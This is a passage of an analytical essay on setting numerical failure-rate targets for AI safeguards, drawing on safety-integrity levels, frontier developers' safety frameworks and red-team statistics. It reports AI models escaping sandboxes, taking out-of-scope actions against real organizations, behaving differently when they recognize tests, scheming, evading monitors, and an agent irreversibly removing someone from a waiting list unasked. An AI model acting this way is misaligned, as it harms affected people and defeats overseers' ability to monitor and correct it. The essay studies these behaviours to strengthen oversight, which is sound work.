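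The example also skips the conversion that Pai makes. The regulator's limit is 10^-9 per hour, but the developer passes if the probability of misclassification is at most 10^-9 per altered image. At ten images a second, that could mean up to 3.6 × 10^-5 misclassifications per hour. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks either. An attacker would search for the rare combinations of pixels that cause misclassification, which random sampling can easily miss.

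Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real one. Their two-stage procedure would be more credible with a limit such as 10^-3 per demand, which developers could check with a few thousand realistic trials, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

### Letting conventional equipment carry the target

If nobody can show that a network is reliable enough, designers can arrange the system so that the network doesn't have to be. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three such arrangements from a draft of TR 5469. A conventional back-up, which may perform less well, can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. A conventional supervisor can restrict the network to actions known to be safe. If neither is possible, the system can combine several networks by voting, preferably networks built by different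 teams with different training data and sensors.

Suppose a learned controller on a train commands a dangerous speed once in 1,000 hours, and a conventional limiter applies the brakes whenever the train goes too fast. The limiter has to act about nine times a year, so the IEC's scale for frequent demands applies, and speeding accidents can't happen more often than the limiter fails. If the limiter fails dangerously 5 × 10^-9 times per hour, which is in the SIL 4 band, the accident rate stays below that figure even if the controller commands dangerous speeds ten times as often. Engineers then have to prove only the limiter's reliability, which they can do by established methods.

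This works because a limiter only has to compare a measured speed with a permitted one. Such a simple comparison cannot detect that a camera has missed a person on the track. If the network produces dangerous outputs at 10^-3 per hour and the monitor cannot recognize one in 1,000 of them, undetected dangerous outputs will occur at 10^-6 per hour, however reliable the monitor's hardware is. To do better, the monitor would need another way of detecting people, such as radar, with different blind spots from the camera's.

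A back-up also needs a safe action to take. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in the air cannot, and even on the ground a false alarm could make it brake in front of another aircraft. Designers can instead restrict when the network operates. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a weld-inspection network that may be used only if the image is bright enough, the part is rotated by no more than 30 degrees and it is within 5 millimeters of its expected position. A conventional program can check limits like these, but not whether the network is right about an image that satisfies them.

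A network placed outside the safety function can still increase risk. In the earlier pressure vessel example, the pressure became dangerous once every ten years. If a learned controller caused this once a year, the shutdown function would need a failure probability ten times lower to keep ruptures equally rare, which could raise the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

A person can also act as the supervisor, but ISO/IEC warns that this may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a self-driving car slows for black ice, and the driver, who can't see the ice, takes over because the car seems too cautious. Pai's braking system also depends on people. The missing warning is only a minor failure because the pilots are looking for the signs themselves. If they came to rely on the warning and looked less carefully, the severity would be higher and the limit of 10^-3 per flight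 hour would be too lenient, even if the network worked as well as before.

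## What numerical targets have been proposed for frontier AI safeguards?

Researchers have proposed that AI developers limit the probability of serious harm, as aircraft manufacturers do, but the most detailed proposals do not recommend a specific probability. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer adds safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually without stating a probability of harm.

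Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish between thresholds for compute, capability and risk. A compute threshold is a number of operations used to train a model, such as the 10^25 that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that need closer scrutiny. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do, and a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability is a better guide, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

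### What developers use now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development plans.

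Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", but it does not define "significantly" as a probability. Some of the policy's thresholds contain numbers, but these describe capabilities. For example, one threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

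Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not implement them in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Even so, in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

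Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "Critical Capability Levels" for severe risks and "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that could appear earlier. Google considers a model acceptable if it is below all these levels. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google may release it once safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". To judge this, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, whether similar models are already available, and how often related incidents have happened. This test is circular unless someone defines the acceptable level, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

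OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy highly capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company kept that framework as the foundation of its approach when it published a second document explaining how its practices align with California law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026).

Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A December 2024 draft, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), asked developers to state when they would stop because their safeguards were insufficient for "keeping risk below an unacceptable level". The passage leaves developers to define that level.

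### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organization SaferAI in December 2025, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. It found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some defined only the severity. For OpenAI, harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. These definitions resemble the severity categories of MIL-STD-882 but lack the standard's probability levels.

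The companies did no better on measurable standards for safeguards, and none scored above 10 percent for quantitative thresholds on safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give two examples of such a threshold: a success rate below 1 percent for jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards) or a refusal rate above 99 percent. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored only 39 percent, the lowest ceiling of the four areas assessed.

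The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI helped write one of the 12 frameworks, and its staff developed the scheme behind the criteria, so it is not neutral. But anyone can check the central finding by reading the frameworks. Google has since added acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but these are also expressed in words rather than numbers.

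Vague commitments are also hard to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could more easily show that a developer had exceeded a stated failure rate than that it had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a measurable goal, which is to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. The result is evidence about the quality of Anthropic's testing, but it does not give the probability that an attacker will get through.

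### What researchers have proposed

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, the most risk they consider acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above it and which safeguards would bring risk back below it. Companies would consider the risk threshold in day-to-day decisions but rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because they can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

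Campos and colleagues at SaferAI propose a similar procedure, which Stelling and colleagues used as their benchmark. A developer states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, then translates this limit into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model passes a test of biological knowledge, its filters must stop a set proportion of attacks. The developer must justify each pair by modeling how harm could occur, and must pause if it cannot meet the safeguard condition.

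The table compares these proposals with a third, an AI counterpart to safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Proposal | Event | Number | Exposure | Who sets it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues, illustration | Someone acquires a biological weapon using the model's instructions | A 0.01% increase in risk | One deployment | Companies for now, ideally regulators | Risk models and expert judgement |
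| Koessler and colleagues, template | Criminals use AI to cause a given amount of economic damage | Left blank | Left open, though a year is suggested for AI risks | As above | As above |
| Campos and colleagues | Harm of a stated severity | Developer must supply one | Developer must specify | Developer | Paired tests of capabilities and safeguards |
| Stelling and colleagues, illustration | A jailbreak succeeds | Below 1% | Not stated, presumably one attempt | Developer | Attacks on the safeguards |
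| SIL counterpart | Safeguards fail to control a hazard | None | None | Industry standards | A safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence |

Both numbers in the table are illustrative and would not be usable without more detail. A limit that looks strict for one deployment could be lax for the whole industry. For example, if each deployment added 0.01 percentage points, or 10^-4, to the probability that someone acquires a biological weapon, and ten developers each deployed four models a year, the total would be 4 × 10^-3 per year. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such event would be about 4 percent.

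The 1 percent example has a similar problem. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 300. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 percent chance of success.

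Other proposals concern the worst outcomes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has published figures for a tolerable risk of human extinction, and the physicist Max Tegmark has called on developers to calculate the probability of losing control of their systems. A regulator would need both a limit like Russell's and an estimate like the one Tegmark requests to decide whether a system was acceptable.

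Caputo and colleagues proposed sorting AI risks into tiers. Other industries often define tiers with two limits. For example, British nuclear regulators limit the annual risk that a plant will kill a given member of the public. They consider a risk above 10^-4 unacceptable and one below 10^-6 broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

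### A SIL for AI?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the levels in developers' frameworks could be the AI counterpart of SILs. They think industry standards for each hazard would be useful, like those carmakers already have, although they acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs. They do not propose numerical bands.

Google's Critical Capability Levels grade how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, so they are closer to the risk assessment that engineers do before choosing a SIL. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels were sets of required safeguards, which made them closer to SILs themselves, but Anthropic now bases its industry recommendations on strong arguments for safety instead of these levels.

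Turning either scheme into SILs would require specifying how much the safeguards must reduce the risk. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. SIL 1 requires at least a tenfold reduction. But a SIL refers to failures in real use, and a model may behave differently in a test.

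### From a limit on harm to a limit on one filter

A limit on harm to society and a limit on a safeguard's failures can differ by many orders of magnitude. A regulator has to divide the societal limit among developers and types of harm, then estimate how often the safeguards will be needed, to derive the limit on a safeguard's failures. All the figures in the example below are invented.

1. **Society.** A regulator decides that frontier AI may add at most 10^-4 per year to the probability of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.
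2. **Developer.** Ten developers share this equally, so each is allowed 10^-5 per year.
3. **Type of harm.** Each developer divides its share equally among five types of attack, which leaves 2 × 10^-6 per year for biological weapons.
4. **Risk without safeguards.** Someone makes one serious attempt a year to use the developer's model for a biological attack. With the model's full help, one attempt in 100 would kill more than 1,000 people, a probability of 10^-2 per year.
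5. **All safeguards together.** They may fail on at most 2 × 10^-6 ÷ 10^-2 = 2 × 10^-4 of attempts, or one in 5,000.
6. **One filter.** Refusal training fails to stop one attempt in ten, and account monitoring misses one in ten of those that remain. The filter may therefore miss at most 2 × 10^-4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 2 × 10^-2 of the attempts that get past both, or one in 50.
7. **One request.** An attempt consists of 1,000 requests, and the attacker needs only one to get through. If the requests are independent, the filter may miss about 2 × 10^-5 of them, or one in 50,000.

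The same limit on harm therefore allows a failure probability of 2 × 10^-4 for all the safeguards together, 2 × 10^-2 for the filter over a whole attempt, and 2 × 10^-5 for the filter on a single request. The first figure is in the SIL 3 band of IEC 61508's low-demand scale.

The sixth step depends on how the safeguards fail together. People who have already beaten two safeguards are likely to be skilled, so tests with ordinary harmful requests would overstate how well the filter works against them. If one attempt in 1,000 used a jailbreak that defeated all three safeguards, their joint failure rate would be at least five times the limit, even if each performed well in its own tests.

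The estimates in the fourth step are even weaker. If the number of attempts and the chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower, the target for all safeguards together could be anywhere from 2 × 10^-6 to 2 × 10^-2, a 10,000-fold range as wide as all four SILs combined. Koessler and colleagues point out that neither companies nor governments can make these estimates well alone, because companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

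The equal shares are also arbitrary, as they were when British regulators divided their allowance among 100 possible aircraft failures. A single limit on total risk would avoid this. For rocket launches, US regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each, then replaced these limits with a combined one of 100 in a million, which is nearly the same total. An AI developer with a single limit of 10^-5 could similarly accept more risk from one type of attack if it had nearly eliminated another.

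### Would a number help?

One argument for numerical targets is that they make different risks comparable. Without a common unit, a company could unintentionally accept much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Verbal estimates are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent and "very unlikely" means one in 20, the chance of misalignment whose harm is not mitigated could be up to 2 percent. If "very unlikely" instead means one in 1,000, the chance is at most 0.04 percent. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have published numerical bands for such phrases.

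A published limit also lets the public take part in a decision that companies now make for them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit. They also argue that setting it in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Almost none of the frameworks SaferAI assessed mentioned seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept.

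However, safety standards in other fields do not agree on one limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10^-6 in a British standard to 10^-11 in a Swiss one. Choosing the Swiss figure would make every target in an allocation 100,000 times stricter than the British one would. Shipping regulators weighed risks against benefits, which they measured by company revenue. This would work poorly for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances. These difficulties are good reasons to debate the limit publicly, but companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even if no one has chosen a number.

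The main objection to numerical targets is false precision, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers do not understand well why models fail. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line. They recommend wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. If estimates of a risk ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-3, for example, a cautious regulator with a limit of 10^-4 would require more safeguards, because the upper estimate exceeds the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus, which makes it hard to say whose estimate should count.

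In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do (Amodei, 2026). A numerical target is compatible with this view. An aircraft's failure rate also depends on its design and maintenance, and regulators set a limit to influence both. Amodei's point is a better reason to distrust old estimates than to reject targets, since an estimate made for one set of safeguards may not hold after the developer changes them.

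Numerical limits could also encourage companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step toward a biological attack, so that no one can easily steer the overall estimate. The assessors could still share a bias, however. If five assessors each underestimated their step by a factor of two, the product of their estimates would be 32 times too low.

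There is also no agreed baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk that AI causes when the danger already exists, as with cyberattacks, but they note that it is unclear whether to compare a new model with a world without AI or with one that already contains competitors' models. If ten companies sold equally dangerous models, each could argue that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, because attackers would use one of the other nine. Each could argue this even if the ten together had greatly increased the risk. Google takes competitors' models into account when it judges a release. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed. A limit on the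 total risk from all developers, divided among them as in the example above, would rule out such arguments, but only if a regulator could apply it to all ten companies.

The objections are stronger against using a single estimate of catastrophic risk to approve or reject a model than against setting a target for one safeguard. For one safeguard, the event and the exposure are easier to define, and developers can at least count failures in tests. A regulator could start with safeguard targets and publish how it allocated risk among them, so that others could challenge each assumption.

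## What evidence could support a number for an AI safeguard?

Tests can support a failure probability of about one in ten to one in a thousand for an AI safeguard, but only against attackers like those in the tests. A lower figure would depend on what future attackers do and on whether the model acts the same way outside tests, and there is little evidence on either.

### Failures out of how many?

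Suppose users send a model a billion requests a day, and 10,000 of them ask for help with a biological weapon. If a filter misses ten of those, it fails on one harmful request in 1,000, but on only one request in 100 million overall. The second figure mostly reflects how many requests are harmless. If harmless traffic doubled, that figure would roughly halve, even though the filter had not improved.

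Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of requests daily, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 10^-9 per request means about one failure a day, and a rate of 10^-12 means about one every three years.

The number of requests that a filter blocks does not measure its reliability either. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing than the previous version, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. That is possible if most of the earlier blocks were false alarms. In the example above, a filter that wrongly blocks one harmless request in 10,000 makes about 100,000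 false blocks a day and only 9,990 correct ones. Its owner could halve the total without letting through any more harmful requests. But the total could also fall because the filter was missing more harmful requests, so only a separate test with harmful requests can show whether it is still as good.

### Attackers who try again

A filter that misses one attempt in 1,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of stopping all of an attacker's 10,000 independent attempts. Another safeguard, such as closing the account, could keep the attacker from making that many attempts.

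Real attempts are not independent. One filter might miss a random one in 1,000 attempts, while another always recognizes 999 kinds of disguised request and never recognizes the thousandth. A random sample of disguises would give both filters the same failure rate. But an attacker who keeps repeating a disguise that the second filter recognizes will never succeed, while one who has learned of the exception will succeed every time. If that knowledge spreads, the measured rate of one in 1,000 will no longer predict how often attacks succeed.

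The choice of attacks can change a monitor's measured miss rate by a factor of about 100. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In the study, the same monitor missed 0.2 to 0.5 percent of an AI agent's harmful actions in standard tests and up to 23 percent after researchers optimized the attacks. On IEC 61508's scale for failures on demand, the standard-test result is in the SIL 2 band, while a 23 percent miss rate is too high for SIL 1.

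### Red-team trials without a success

Red-teamers attack a system at the request of a developer or government, before criminals do. By the 3/r rule for failure-free testing, 300 attacks with no successes would support an attack success rate below 1 percent, and 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1 percent.

Those attempts have to be independent, though, and each red-teamer tends to reuse the same ideas. If 30 people make 100 attempts each and every attempt fails, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000. The result then shows only that fewer than about 10 percent of such people would succeed within 100 attempts.

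It makes more sense to count whole campaigns, meaning everything one attacker or team tries within a fixed time. The table below shows how much work this takes if each campaign lasts 20 hours and a person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Failure probability to show, per campaign | Campaigns without a success | Red-team work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-1 | 30 | 4 months for one person |
| 10^-2 | 300 | 3 person-years |
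| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 30 person-years |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 300 person-years |

A large developer could gather the evidence in the first two rows for every important safeguard, and the evidence in the third row occasionally. Automated attackers could make many more attempts, but their results apply to human attackers only if both find the same weaknesses.

At present, skilled red-teamers usually succeed in bypassing AI safeguards. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

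That improvement will deter some attackers, but it is a measure of effort and can't be converted into a probability without knowing how long attackers persist. A safeguard that takes six hours to defeat might stop almost everyone who gives up after one hour but almost nobody who has a week. Anyone who gives a failure probability for a safeguard therefore has to specify the attackers' skill, access and time limit.

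### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Language models are easier to study than pumps and valves in one way, because researchers can calculate the chance of one exact answer without waiting for the model to produce it, even if that chance is one in a trillion. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probability of a complete answer is the product of these token probabilities. But a dangerous answer can be worded in too many ways for anyone to add up the probabilities of every wording.

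In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a model would produce one specific token in response to artificially generated prompts. Jones and colleagues extended the idea to broader behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They start from a request's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model will respond harmfully when sent it once. Most of the risk is in the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst ones.

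The method extrapolates to those missing requests. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

and they fit the constants c and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose that one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. With ten times as many requests, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that it will shrink by a third again for each further factor of ten, to about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The riskiest of a million requests would then have an elicitation probability of about 10^-1.2, or 6.5 percent, although only one test request in 1,000 exceeded 0.01 percent. The forecast is sensitive to the data, and would be 0.9 percent if the first figure had been 10^-5 instead of 10^-6.

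When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72 percent across all the misuse settings they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. These are good results for a hard problem, but a factor of ten is the width of an entire SIL band, so a forecast like this can suggest which band a model belongs in but cannot confirm it.

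Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold in their experiments. Going from 1,000 test requests to one day's traffic of a billion would mean extrapolating a millionfold. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would take a test just as large. They also assume that requests in use resemble those in the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

Several methods published in 2026 make such estimates cheaper or more accurate:

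- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each test request and uses the results to forecast the worst case among new ones. If 99.9 percent of requests are below some danger threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds it is 63 percent. The experiment used 309 questions, each paraphrased in 25 ways, with 30 percent of the resulting requests for testing and the rest standing in for deployment.
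- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is aimed at probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. It divides a rare event into stages and estimates the probability of each stage given the one before. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each would give 10^-9, and researchers could estimate each stage from a modest sample.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Unlike many earlier methods, theirs does not require training a second model.

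These methods could produce a credible 10^-9, but it would describe the model's randomness, not the attacker's choices. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) holds the request fixed and estimates how often the model gives a rare response to it. An attacker looks for a different request that makes the response more likely. The estimates are therefore more useful for harm from ordinary use. Jones and colleagues also tested that case by forecasting how often a model would choose options such as seeking power when given 100,000 different sets of instructions for everyday jobs. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, so the model might act differently in real work.

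### What recent measured rates count

Developers and governments now publish failure rates for frontier models, but rates for the same model can differ more than tenfold because they measure different things.

Anthropic tested how often Claude Mythos 5.2 would use credentials or files from outside its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Pogorelec reports that the model did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so 3.1 percent is the chance that the model crosses a weak boundary. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, accurately describes the result as a lower "tendency" to escape. To estimate how often the model would escape in use, one would also need to know how often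 real sandboxes are that weak.

AISI measured ability instead of tendency by asking models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45 percent of attempts, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). That percentage excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of runs there. A reader could therefore see 3, 16 or 45 percent reported for Mythos 5.2, but none of these figures is the probability that a safeguard will fail in use.

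In another AISI test, Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 percent. AISI had given the model internet access, a practice it has since stopped, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in general releases. In IEC 61508 terms, the 21 percent is closer to a demand rate than to a failure rate, because it shows how often safeguards would have had to act.

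### When a model recognizes a test

A valve works the same way on a test rig as in a plant, but a language model may behave differently in tests than in use. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases.

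A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic therefore uses a stricter measure: a judge examines evidence from inside the model and decides whether awareness of the test influenced a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness had such an influence in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

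If a model recognizes tests, its estimated failure rate could be far too low. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 test runs, which would ordinarily support a failure rate below 0.1 percent. If it behaved well in 43 percent of the runs only because it recognized a test, 1,710 informative runs remain, and the limit rises to about 0.18 percent. If the share is 96 percent, only 120 runs are informative and the limit is 2.5 percent. An observed failure rate can mislead even more. If a model misbehaved in 3 percent of runs, all among the 4 percent in which it did not suspect a test, its failure rate when it does not suspect a test would be 75 percent.

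Suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a belief that nothing was real does not fully explain its conduct.

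Nobody yet knows how much of the improvement in newer models' behavior is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Until someone measures the effect of this recognition, it is reasonable to treat bad behavior in a test as strong evidence and good behavior as weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as strong evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

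The problem mainly affects safeguards that depend on the model's own behavior, such as refusal training. Red-team results should carry over to deployment better for a separate filter that only classifies text, because there is no obvious reason it would work differently in a test.

### Incident records from real use

Checking a very low failure rate can take billions of requests, which only real use provides. But incident records are less reliable for AI safeguards than fleet records are for aircraft, because airliner crashes get noticed, while a model can give someone dangerous instructions without anybody at the developer knowing.

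Recent incidents show how much the count depends on how carefully a company looks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then searched its own records and found three earlier cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Before that search, Anthropic's count would have been zero. Lu and Bengio (2026) report in *AI Safety* that OpenAI staff noticed an early sign, unauthorized communication between agents, in May but did not recognize the wider risk, and that a broader investigation started only on July 19.

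If reviewers detect a fraction d of all failures, N requests without a detected failure support a failure rate below 3/(d × N) at 95 percent confidence. For a billion requests, the limit is 3 × 10^-9 if reviewers detect every failure and 3 × 10^-7 if they detect only one in 100. Developers rarely know d, and it may be especially low when the monitor resembles the filter, because the monitor will tend to overlook the same requests that the filter missed. A developer who relies on such a monitor could record no failures in a month when the filter failed repeatedly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI checked its monitor for cheating by models against examples that people had found by hand, but still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

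Like fleet records, incident records are better at disproving a low rate than at supporting one, but they can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had tested for. Lu and Bengio describe a user who asked an agent about moving up a gym-class waiting list. The agent removed the person at the front without asking anyone, and then could not undo it. They argue that no single organization or country sees enough failures and near misses to identify every emerging risk, and want common formats for sharing the evidence. Aviation already has something similar in its accident investigations.

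### Stating confidence in a safety case

Developers can combine all this evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability inside a claim from confidence in the argument for it. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, and predictions of that kind turn out right 95 percent of the time, the 95 percent describes the forecasting rather than the weather.

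The distinction limits what a safety case can support. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident that a filter misses no more than one harmful request in 1,000. If the filter would miss every harmful request if that claim is wrong, its expected miss rate is about 5 percent. If it would instead miss one in ten, the expected rate is about 0.6 percent, six times the claimed figure. Doubt about the argument can therefore matter more than the number it supports, as it can for a calculated aircraft failure rate.

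Even 95 percent confidence is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case claiming that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to be true, so 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). By the same arithmetic, a full case with 70 such components would require about 99.93 percent confidence in each. Giving several independent arguments for the same claim can reduce this difficulty, because if one is wrong, the others still support the conclusion.

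People also have to supply the confidence figures. Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models in place of human experts, which makes the process easier for others to repeat. But if the models share a bias, repeating the process will reproduce that bias. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are difficult to obtain, though trying to produce them improves the argument. They also note that frontier AI has no standard that specifies how much assurance is enough, as DO-178C does for aircraft software.

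Feakins and colleagues object, more basically, that many safety cases for frontier AI amount to a claim that the developer looked for problems before release and found none. An aircraft engine is fit for service because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step in the argument. This is a good reason to include evidence about training and design in an AI safety case. But such evidence doesn't yield a failure rate, for the same reason that nobody can calculate one from the steps in DO-178C.

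### Layers and updates

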